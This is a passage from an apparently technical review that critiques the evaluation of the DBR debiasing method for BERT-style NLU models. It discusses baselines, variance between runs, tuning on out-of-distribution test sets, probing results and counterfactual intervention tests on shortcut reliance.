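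On MNLI-hard, they list a score for only one competing method, 76.8%. They omit the product-of-experts results from *Mind the Trade-off*, where that method gained 3.0 points over ordinary BERT on the matched hard set and 2.8 on the mismatched one. Soft masking gained 1.8 points, but the two papers used different hard items, so this comparison is also approximate.

Soft masking looks better when both MNLI and HANS scores count. Reweighting, product of experts, soft label encoding and Debiasing Masks all lost between 2.5 and 3.8 points on MNLI compared with ordinary BERT. Soft masking lost nothing, and among the methods above with a HANS score over 68%, only DCT matched that. But small differences in the MNLI column are unreliable, because Li and colleagues used the mismatched development set and Clark and colleagues used the matched one. *Mind the Trade-off* reports that ordinary BERT scored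 84.3% on the matched set and 84.7% on the mismatched one.

### Which version of a rival?

The reweighting, product-of-experts and confidence-regularization rows come from versions that don't require knowing the shortcut in advance. That is a reasonable choice, since DBR doesn't require it either. But the learned-mixin row comes from a model built around word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests.

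The choice of which version of a rival method to compare affects the ranking. On HANS, reweighting scored 69.2% and confidence regularization 69.1% in versions designed around word overlap, both higher than soft masking. He et al., whose paper shares an author with DBR, list confidence regularization at 69.1% because they chose the best published version of each rival.

Two better results are also missing. Utama and colleagues also tested annealing in the paper from which Li and colleagues took the three rows. Annealing gradually gives shortcut samples more weight during training, and with it, reweighting reached 69.7% on HANS without the shortcut being specified in advance. Ghaddar and colleagues' model beat soft masking by 2.6 points on HANS, 4.6 on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric and 4.7 on PAWS. On the ID sets, it scored 1.3 points lower on MNLI and 0.5 lower on the Quora pairs, but 0.5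 higher on FEVER.

Reweighting scores 57.4% on PAWS in Li and colleagues' table, far above soft masking. But it scores 85.2% on the Quora development set, 5.8 points below ordinary BERT, while soft masking is only 0.3 points below.

These two reweighting figures are hard to trace. Utama and colleagues report an F1 score for each class on the Quora data, not accuracy. Accuracy can be calculated from these scores because, with two classes, the error rate is the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores' distances from 100%. For reweighting without annealing, this gives accuracies of about 83% on the Quora set and 61% on PAWS. Ghaddar and colleagues list 85.2% and 57.4% beside the MNLI and HANS scores of the annealed version, so the row probably combines two versions of reweighting.

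### The ordinary BERT row

The baseline scores matter as much as the rivals' scores because every claimed improvement depends on them. Six of the eight scores that Li and colleagues give for ordinary BERT match those in Ghaddar and colleagues' table. A seventh, 63.1% on version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric, matches Utama and colleagues' score. The HANS score of 62.4% is the one Clark and colleagues published in 2019. These matches make it more likely that Li and colleagues took the scores from other papers, as the previous section suggested.

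A different baseline could remove some of DBR's gains:

- On PAWS, soft masking's 41.8% is 8.3 points above the 33.5% in the table. But Meissner and colleagues got 44.3% from ordinary BERT, averaged over five runs.
- On the FEVER development set, soft masking's 86.4% appears to be an improvement on 85.6%. But Lyu and colleagues got 87.1% from ordinary BERT.

Li and colleagues could have avoided this problem with almost no extra work by running DBR's identification model on the test sets. That model is an ordinary BERT that they had already trained for 12 epochs.

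### The bias-only model can matter more than the method

Lyu and colleagues retrained reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization, and used the same TinyBERT bias-only model for these methods and DCT. Together with the earlier results, theirs show how much each method's HANS score depends on the bias-only model.

| Bias-only model | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
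|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap classifier | 69.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 samples | 68.6 | 68.5 | 67.7 |
| TinyBERT | 66.2 | 67.3 | 64.9 |

Across the three rows, confidence regularization varies by 4.2 points and reweighting by 3.0. Some of this variation comes from other differences between the experiments, such as the number of epochs. But the largest difference between methods within a row is 2.4 points, and no method is best in all three rows. A ranking that takes each method's score from a different paper therefore partly reflects which bias-only model each paper used.

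In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, DCT scored higher than the other three methods on every OOD set, and only DCT kept ordinary BERT's accuracy on all three ID sets. On FEVER, the others lost 1.8 to 4.8 points. The ranking of those three depended on the test. Confidence regularization came last of the three on HANS but first on a set of scrambled sentences used to test models trained on SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI. Scores on the scrambled set had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so even large differences are uncertain.

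A bias-only model built around the test's own shortcut raises a further problem. It can produce a high score on that test without making the model more reliable in general. Utama and colleagues checked this by taking models trained on MNLI with confidence regularization and testing them on four other inference datasets, without further tuning. These are the changes from ordinary BERT, in percentage points:

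| Test set | Word-overlap classifier | BERT trained on 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | +7.6 | +6.2 |
| SICK | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | +1.4 | +0.4 |

The version designed around word overlap gained more on HANS but less on the other four sets, where its average gain was 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the other version. Both averages are much smaller than the HANS gains, so a gain of 6 or 7 points on HANS is evidently a poor predictor of how much a model will improve on inference data not designed to expose word overlap.

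### Differences between training runs

Retraining the same model can change its OOD score by more than most debiasing methods do. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Only two things differed between runs: the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training samples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the matched MNLI development set. These are their results on HANS, in percent:

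| HANS group | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence, entailment | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent, entailment | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Accuracy varies most on the non-entailment pairs that test lexical overlap. On pairs that swap subject and object, one model got none right and another got 66%.

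Each group makes up a sixth of HANS, so the 50-point range in that one group can move the total by more than 8 points. The figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 3 points for the whole test, depending on whether the groups' scores rise and fall together. Variation of that size is enough to explain soft masking's lead over hard masking.

The same data better supports DBR's gain over ordinary BERT. The mean HANS score over the 100 runs is about 57%. A model that matched the highest result in every group would score 65%, while hard masking scored 67.4% and soft masking 68.6%. Luck with the starting weights is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. Training time might explain part of it, since McCoy and colleagues trained for 3 epochs and Li and colleagues for 12.

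*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about these 100 models. Those that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Both groups fit the training data about equally well. If a debiased model can also end up in either kind of basin, the average of three or five runs depends heavily on how many land in each.

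ID scores vary less, but the variation can still mislead. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a paraphrase identification dataset. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but with unlimited test items it would have been an estimated 0.21. Most of the variation therefore came from which items each model got right, not from differences in overall quality. The 15% of runs that scored best on the validation set were just 0.09 points above average on the test set, so the best score from several runs would mostly reflect luck.

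### Tuning on the OOD test set

Many debiasing methods have settings that need tuning, but most OOD sets have no separate portion for this. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned their method on the OOD test sets and list four earlier papers that did the same, including Clark and colleagues'. They call this "not ideal" because it assumes knowledge that a user would not have. To limit the effect, they used the same settings for all three tasks, and they report that several other combinations worked about as well.

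Lyu and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. DCT has a confidence threshold for deciding which of the bias-only model's mistakes to learn from. They tried five values:

| Threshold | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84.12 | 66.27 |
| 0.5 | 84.15 | 67.13 |
| 0.6 | 84.19 | 68.30 |
| 0.7 | 84.17 | 66.81 |
| 0.8 | 84.25 | 64.91 |

Their main results use 0.6, the best value on HANS. Someone who had only the MNLI scores would have picked 0.8, the worst value on HANS, and would have reported 64.9% on HANS instead of 68.3%. The MNLI differences are too small to guide the choice. Two other DCT settings also use the values that score best on HANS.

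Tuning on the test set can produce an apparent gain when there is no real one. Suppose five settings are equally good and a researcher trains each one once. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest of the five scores will on average be 2.9 points above the true value. With ten settings, the excess is 3.8 points.

Utama and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their settings using only the training data. Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose DBR's settings, so we don't know how tuning affected its scores.

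### Averages that hide a loss

An OOD set that consists mostly of counterexamples to a shortcut, such as the Quora part of PAWS, rewards any model that predicts the shortcut's label less often. The class results in *Mind the Trade-off* show what happens to both kinds of pair:

| Training method | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | Mean of the two | Quora duplicates | Quora non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
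| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 | 77.5 | 91.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 | 85.0 | 91.5 |

In Li and colleagues' table, learned-mixin scores 56.8% on PAWS, 23 points above ordinary BERT. With both classes weighted equally, the gain is about 7 points. The method also lost 11 points on ordinary Quora duplicates, a larger drop than in the overall ID score.

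Such a shift could account for all of soft masking's gain on PAWS. Changing a random quarter of ordinary BERT's "duplicate" answers on PAWS to "not duplicate" would lower its accuracy by about 24 points on the duplicates and raise it by about 23 on the non-duplicates. Because there are more than twice as many non-duplicates, overall accuracy would rise by about 8 points, roughly what soft masking gained. Soft masking hardly changed the score on the ordinary Quora pairs, so it can't have switched answers at random everywhere. But it might have done so on pairs with nearly the same words, and Li and colleagues report no results by class that would rule this out.

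The HANS average is harder to inflate, because randomly switching ordinary BERT's predictions would lower its accuracy on entailment pairs more than it would raise its accuracy on non-entailment pairs. The average can still hide a loss on entailment pairs, as the earlier results for product of experts showed. On constituent pairs, the accuracy of Utama and colleagues' reweighted model rose from 14.5% to 42.3% for non-entailment but fell from 99.4% to 92.8% for entailment.

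A model that improves on one shortcut can also get worse on another. Meissner and colleagues collected MNLI entailment pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, where the negation shortcut gives the wrong answer. Ordinary BERT got 78.5% of them right, while the version of Debiasing Masks with the highest HANS score in DBR's table got 75.6%. Another version, which used a hypothesis-only model to find shortcut samples, got 79.0% of the negation pairs right but scored only 64.3% on HANS.

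### A broader comparison

*FAIRFLOW* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) tested methods on a wider range of data. Its method, FairFlow, creates damaged copies of each sample, for example by shuffling the words, removing the premise or erasing 90% of the numbers in the network's internal representation. It trains the model to give all labels equal probability on these copies and to remain confident on the intact text.

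The comparison covers FairFlow, ordinary fine-tuning and six other debiasing methods. The table shows results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over BERT and two other language models. The stress tests use deliberately difficult examples, and the transfer test is SNLI.

| Training method | MNLI | Stress tests | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 78.7 |
| Debiasing Masks | 83.5 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 78.3 |
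| Kernel-Whitening | 84.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 78.4 |
| Product of experts | 83.4 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 77.5 |
| LWBC | 80.7 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 77.7 |
| IEGDB | 84.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 78.1 |
| READ | 80.8 | 61.5 | 63.4 | 75.1 |
| FairFlow | 85.1 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 79.6 |

Debiasing Masks, which had the highest HANS score in DBR's table, did not raise the HANS score here. Four of the six competing methods did raise it, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. But all six scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI, and only one scored higher on the stress tests, by 0.1 points. Selecting methods by their HANS scores could therefore favour models that are slightly worse on most other data.

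The results for models trained on the Quora pairs are more encouraging. All six competing methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS, the stress tests and the transfer test, MRPC.

FairFlow had the highest score in every column for MNLI, but its developers ran the comparison. Their main results include no measure of spread, and their reproduction of IEGDB, which has no public code, scored a few points below IEGDB's published results. Neither this comparison nor Lyu and colleagues' includes DBR.

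### A fair test of hard against soft masking

A fair test would train BERT with hard masking, with soft masking and with neither, using the same code, number of epochs and batch size. Each run would train a new identification model and use its tokens for both versions of DBR, so that neither benefits from a better choice of tokens. It would also include the controls from the previous section, such as hard masking with a weaker penalty and random masking at the same rate.

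Each version should have its own penalty weight, chosen from the same list of values. Choosing by ID accuracy alone would be too unreliable, as the DCT thresholds show. The researchers could instead set aside part of the OOD data for tuning:

- On HANS, they could tune on some of the sentence templates and test on the others.
- The second version of FEVER-Symmetric has separate development items.
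- PAWS has Quora training pairs that are separate from its test pairs.

This would give both versions some knowledge of the shortcuts, but the same amount, and the final test items would remain unseen.

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that the test needs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

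runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For the 1.2-point lead on HANS, this means 16 runs of each version if $\sigma$ is 1.2 points, as for confidence regularization in *Mind the Trade-off*, or 74 if it is 2.6, as for product of experts. The 4.1-point lead on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric would need about 11 runs even if $\sigma$ were 3.3.

The researchers should decide in advance which OOD score is the main result and how large an ID loss they would accept. They should report the mean and spread for all six HANS groups, for duplicates and non-duplicates in PAWS, and for both MNLI development sets. They should also test the MNLI models on entailment pairs that contain negations and on datasets such as SNLI, SICK and SciTail, which were not designed around the shortcuts DBR aims to remove. Publishing every model's answer to every item would let others separate variation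 between runs from variation between test items.

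## Does a debiased model stop using the shortcut?

A debiased model that scores higher on HANS makes fewer errors where the overlap shortcut fails. That alone doesn't show that it has stopped using the shortcut. Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs different evidence:

- The model is right more often when the shortcut points to the wrong label. OOD test sets measure this.
- The model's predictions no longer depend on the shortcut. Testing this means changing only the shortcut in a text, leaving the correct label the same, and comparing the predictions.
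- The model's internal vectors no longer contain the shortcut. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect the shortcut from those vectors.

The first claim can be true without the second, for example if the model simply predicts entailment less often. The second can be true without the third, because a model can detect the word "not" without giving it too much weight.

### Li and colleagues' evidence for DBR

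Li and colleagues criticize earlier debiasing methods for leaving it unclear whether models depend less on superficial features. They offer three observations about DBR, but each has other plausible explanations.

One example is the MNLI pair "Sweeney we are flying low" and "We are flying low to the ground". Before debiasing, "Sweeney" has by far the highest attribution score. After debiasing, the scores are spread more evenly over the words. Ordinary BERT chose the wrong label, giving it a probability of 39%, while the debiased model chose the correct label and gave it 68%.

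However, both pictures show how much each word contributes to the correct label, even though ordinary BERT chose a different one. "Sweeney" raised BERT's score for the correct label, so the example doesn't show a shortcut causing an error. DBR also trains the model to make the same prediction without its three most influential words, which should spread the scores even if those words are genuine evidence. Two ordinary BERTs from different training runs might differ just as much on a single pair. Average scores for known shortcut words, over many samples and several runs, would be much stronger evidence.

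The debiased model is also less confident than ordinary BERT, most clearly on FEVER and PAWS, but this could happen without it relying any less on the shortcut. The consistency penalty can lower confidence directly, whether or not the hidden words are shortcuts. A model can also become less confident without changing how it decides. If a model gives three labels 90%, 5% and 5%, halving all its scores before the softmax changes these to 68%, 16% and 16%, but it would still choose the same label for every sample. On PAWS, the soft-masking model still gets 58% of the pairs wrong, so lower confidence there mostly means less confident errors. Comparing the drop in confidence on samples with and without a known shortcut would be more informative.

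Third, the training loss falls more slowly with DBR during the first epoch. Li and colleagues reason that models learn shortcuts first, so slower learning suggests less attention to shortcuts. But almost any extra penalty could slow training, including one based on randomly masked words. Li and colleagues also don't specify whether the DBR curves include the penalty, and including it would automatically raise them. If the ordinary curve comes from the identification model, each of its steps covers 32 samples instead of 18, so its loss would fall faster per step. The curves also cover only the first of twelve epochs, so the model could still learn the shortcut later.

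### Can a probe still find the shortcut?

Mendelson and Belinkov tested the third claim in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT with and without debiasing, removed the final classification layer, and trained a linear probe on the CLS vector. The probe had to answer one of three yes-or-no questions about the input:

- Does the hypothesis or claim contain one of 27 negative words, such as "not" or "never"?
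- Does every word of the hypothesis also occur in the premise?
- Is the hypothesis an unbroken stretch of the premise?

The researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes". They measured accuracy, but also how easily the probe learned. To do this, they trained it on 2% of the samples and had it predict the next few, then trained it on 3%, and so on. Each prediction costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. Compression compares the total cost with the cost of guessing:

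$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Guessing takes one bit per answer, or 18,542 bits for the MNLI overlap question. A compression of 3.2 means the probe needed about 5,800 bits, and 4.8 means about 3,900, so higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract.

The table shows some of the overlap results, averaged over five runs. The last column is accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs that test lexical overlap.

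| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

All eight debiased models trained on MNLI did better on these HANS pairs than ordinary BERT, and the overlap was easier to extract from all of them. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened debiased focal loss by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, compression rose further. Nine other properties, such as verb tense, became only slightly easier to extract, so debiasing didn't make the vectors richer in general.

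The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On SNLI, two of the debiased models had lower compression for overlap than ordinary BERT but still did better on HANS.

Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the more a method improved out-of-distribution accuracy, the easier the shortcut became to extract. The correlation was positive in six of seven comparisons, with values from 0.29 to 0.76. But each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level. The evidence that debiasing often makes a shortcut easier to extract is much stronger than the evidence that this effect is largest for the methods that most improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

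### Why debiasing might make a shortcut easier to extract

The model may still encode the feature because it needs it. To understand "not good", it has to represent "not" along with the word it modifies, and a probe can detect "not" from the combination. Joshi and colleagues expect necessary features such as negation and overlap to remain detectable for this reason. Features with no bearing on the label should fade once they stop predicting it.

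Alternatively, the model may learn to correct for the shortcut instead of ignoring it. If it lowers the probability of entailment whenever two sentences share all their words, it must first detect that they do. Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization keep the shortcut features and only change how strongly each one counts towards a label.

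Joshi and colleagues' experiments help separate these explanations. They measured how easily a probe could extract word overlap and the planted "!!" from RoBERTa-large. In the original training data, "!!" appeared with the neutral label 90% of the time. To make the "balanced data", they removed samples until the feature no longer predicted the label.

| Training method | Compression for overlap | Compression for "!!" |
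|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

With balanced data, the useless "!!" became much harder to extract while overlap stayed as easy to extract as before, as the first explanation predicts. But product of experts and debiased focal loss left "!!" almost as easy to extract as before. A model doesn't need "!!" to understand a sentence, so the results for these two methods fit the second explanation better. Both explanations may be true, depending on the method.

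### DCT makes shortcuts harder to extract

Lyu and colleagues designed DCT to remove shortcut features from the vectors themselves and tested it with Mendelson and Belinkov's probes. The table reports the probes' compression scores.

| Training method | MNLI, overlap | MNLI, unbroken stretch | MNLI, negative words | FEVER, negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 2.57 |
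| Reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 2.77 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 2.82 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 2.21 |

The first three debiasing methods make shortcuts easier to extract, consistent with the earlier finding, but DCT makes them harder to extract. DCT also raised accuracy on HANS, so a model can improve on out-of-distribution data while its shortcuts become harder to extract.

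DCT doesn't remove the shortcuts. On MNLI, the probes were still 80% to 89% accurate. Mendelson and Belinkov found a compression of 1.9 for overlap before fine-tuning, so DCT undid only about a third of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning. A linear probe can also miss information that DCT has rearranged but not removed.

Lyu and colleagues also plotted the CLS vectors of 200 HANS pairs in two dimensions. Entailment and non-entailment pairs were mixed together for ordinary BERT but better separated for DCT. All 200 pairs have high overlap, so the plot doesn't show whether DCT's vectors contain less information about overlap.

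Li and colleagues didn't probe DBR. Its penalty compares only the final predictions, so nothing in the loss directly removes shortcuts from the vectors.

Completely removing a shortcut may not be a good goal. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) erased the directions in BERT's vectors that encoded shortcuts such as overlap and negation, and accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points.

### Changing only the shortcut

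Probes show what information a model has, not whether its predictions depend on it. OOD sets don't reliably show this either, because their sentences usually differ from the training data in other ways besides the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues found that BERT-base correctly classified only 12.9% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, but 82.5% of the non-entailment pairs in MNLI's development data where over 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of BERT's errors may come from those constructions.

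An intervention test compares two versions of the same sample. These invented edits use the premise about the woman selling bamboo sticks to two men:

| Purpose | Original hypothesis | Edited hypothesis | Correct label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the shortcut | The woman has company. | The woman is not alone. | Entailment |
| Remove the shortcut | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | A woman is giving all her sticks away. | Contradiction |
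| Control | The woman has company. | The woman has people with her. | Entailment |

Simply deleting "not" wouldn't work, because it would change the correct label. The edit has to rephrase the sentence so that the meaning survives.

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of samples whose predicted label changes. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of language models that simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, reports it along with the average change in probability. In one test, removing a shortcut flipped 11% of predictions from a fully fine-tuned model, but none from a model with only its final layer trained.

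The flip rate can miss a shortcut's effect on confident predictions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show why with a formula for two-label tasks:

$$\operatorname{logit} p(x,s) = \operatorname{logit} p^{*}(x) + \lambda(s),\qquad \lambda(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)}$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, $p^{*}$ is the prediction from genuine evidence alone, and $\lambda(s)$ is the shortcut's contribution. Like product of experts, the formula assumes that the shortcut and the genuine evidence are independent once the label is known. Suppose a word occurs in 30% of samples with label 1 and 10% of the others. Whenever it occurs, it contributes $\log 3$, or 1.10. This flips the prediction if the probability was 40%, by raising it to 67%, but only raises a probability of 90%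 to 96%.

Probability changes have the opposite weakness, because they shrink when a model becomes less confident on all inputs, even if its predictions and flips stay the same. Since DBR lowers confidence, a test of DBR should report both flips and probability changes.

The control edit matters because any change to a text might affect the prediction. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a similar control to test classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers varied how strongly the angle of the X-ray predicted the diagnosis in the training data. The stronger this correlation was, the more often changing the angle changed the prediction. Random alterations to the image had about the same effect however strong the correlation was, so the classifiers were responding to the angle and not just to any change.

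### An intervention test on BERT

Ravuru and Srivastava ran an intervention test on BERT-base trained on MNLI. They had GPT-4o propose patterns that might be shortcuts, each written as a line of code, and kept ten that predicted a label in the data. GPT-4o then rewrote samples to remove a pattern without changing the label. They used the code to check that the pattern was gone and a second language model to check that the label still held.

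The table gives five of the ten results. The last column shows the percentage-point change, after the edit, in the probability of the label that the pattern suggests, with standard deviations over three training runs.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Samples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 ± 3.2 |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 188 | −13.2 ± 3.0 |
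| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 ± 2.8 |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 ± 1.7 |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 ± 1.8 |

The researchers concluded that BERT uses all ten patterns except the last one in the table, even though that pattern had the strongest association with contradiction in the data. But its effect is nearly as large as that of negation, and 27 samples are too few to rule out that BERT uses it.

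The effect sizes are uncertain because some edits changed more than the intended pattern. A human reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that five had weakened the original meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If the correct label changes in 10% of samples, even a perfect model's average probability for the old label could fall by up to 10 percentage points, which is more than the effect for negation. The edits also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of its pattern.

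In a test on film reviews, GPT-4o removed words such as "brilliant" but kept the sentiment, and the average change in BERT's predictions was under one point. This is some evidence that rewriting alone has little effect on the predictions. It also suggests that BERT can judge a review without its most obvious sentiment word if the rest of the text still conveys the opinion.

The same edits can test a debiased model. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced by pattern and label, they reserved the edits for evaluation. If the changes became smaller after debiasing but stayed clearly below zero, BERT would still be using the patterns, but relying on them less.

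### Switching off the parts that use a shortcut

Eshuijs and colleagues combined interventions with a search inside GPT-2, using their film reviews with planted actors' names. A name is easier to test than "not" because changing it doesn't change the sentiment. In one model, accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with a random name as the control and 63.5% with the name tied to negative reviews.

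To find where in the network the name affected the prediction, researchers copied internal values from a run with one name into a run with the other and recorded how the prediction changed. The effect passed mainly through the first layer and a few attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) near the end of the network. Copying only the values along this route reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews.

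With the late heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points across positive and negative reviews, down from 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The early layers still processed the names as before, so the network still contained the shortcut, but its predictions depended on it much less.

Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for those that are switched off. The heads they found probably have no exact counterparts in BERT, but the same copying test would work there. Running it on an ordinary model and a DBR model would show whether masking had weakened the route from the shortcut to the prediction.

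## Do the results carry over to models other than BERT-base?

Li and colleagues tested both versions of DBR only on BERT-base. They designed DBR for models fine-tuned on a task, and they leave prompted language models such as Llama-2 and Mistral to future work. A prompted model gets the task as an instruction in its input, often with no fine-tuning.

The closest direct evidence is a test of soft label encoding on RoBERTa-base by He and colleagues, though it covered only fact verification. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was pre-trained for longer on more text. With soft label encoding, its accuracy rose from 59.2% to 63.2% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric and from 64.7% to 67.5% on version 2, and fell from 88.1% to 87.9% on FEVER. The gains of 4.0 and 2.8 points are somewhat smaller than BERT's 5.2 and 4.7, and on test sets of about 700 items they amount to roughly 28 and 20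 more correct answers. Even without soft label encoding, RoBERTa scores 59.2% on version 1, the same as BERT with soft masking.

### Model size and pre-training

A stronger encoder can learn more from the few training samples where a shortcut fails. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pre-trained models get their robustness from such counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, these models did as badly as models trained from scratch. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, under 0.1% of its training data.

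Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of different sizes normally on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They used two training programs, one from the Hugging Face library and one of their own. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across runs. The MNLI scores come from their own program.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, matched | HANS, library program | HANS, own program |
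|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 67.4 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 80.0 | 51.0 ± 0.3 | 52.0 ± 0.4 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 54.0 ± 0.8 | 69.0 ± 4.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 72.0 ± 2.0 | 77.8 ± 2.4 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.5 | 70.6 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 1.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 ± 1.1 | 77.7 ± 1.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 80.0 ± 0.6 | 82.1 ± 1.0 |

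Scores stay close to chance for models up to the size of BERT-medium, then rise a lot with size. Parameter count doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because RoBERTa-base does much better than BERT-base at about the same size, and ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, scores about 70% with only 17 million parameters.

The BERT-base row matters most for judging DBR. BERT-base scores 54% or 69% depending on the training program, and the higher score, an average over 16 runs of four epochs, is about the same as soft masking's 68.6%. Training settings could therefore explain part of DBR's gain.

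However, longer training alone may not be the reason. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compares models after one and six epochs on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Each accuracy is the median of six fine-tuning runs, and the last column averages the two before it.

| Model | Epochs | Overlap rule is right | Overlap rule is wrong | Mean |
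|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Training BERT-base for five more epochs made it predict entailment less often but barely improved its average. RoBERTa-base gained 33 points, almost all of it on pairs where the rule fails. The MNLI scores of these four models rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, so anyone looking only at the ordinary development set would have missed the change.

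PAWS remained hard. RoBERTa-large got 94.8% of the duplicates right after six epochs but only 23.9% of the non-duplicates. The best model, ELECTRA-large, got 93.7% of the duplicates and 42.0% of the non-duplicates right, for an overall accuracy of 56.6%.

Bandel and colleagues think the advantage of larger models starts in pre-training. They used perplexity (lower is better) to measure how well the pre-trained models predicted words in 3,000 new sentences. RoBERTa-large's perplexity was only slightly lower than RoBERTa-base's on probable sentences (2.2 against 2.4), but a third lower on improbable ones (9.4 against 14.1). This fits the idea that larger models handle rare patterns better, but it doesn't show that the same ability produces the HANS scores.

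### Does debiasing still help a stronger model?

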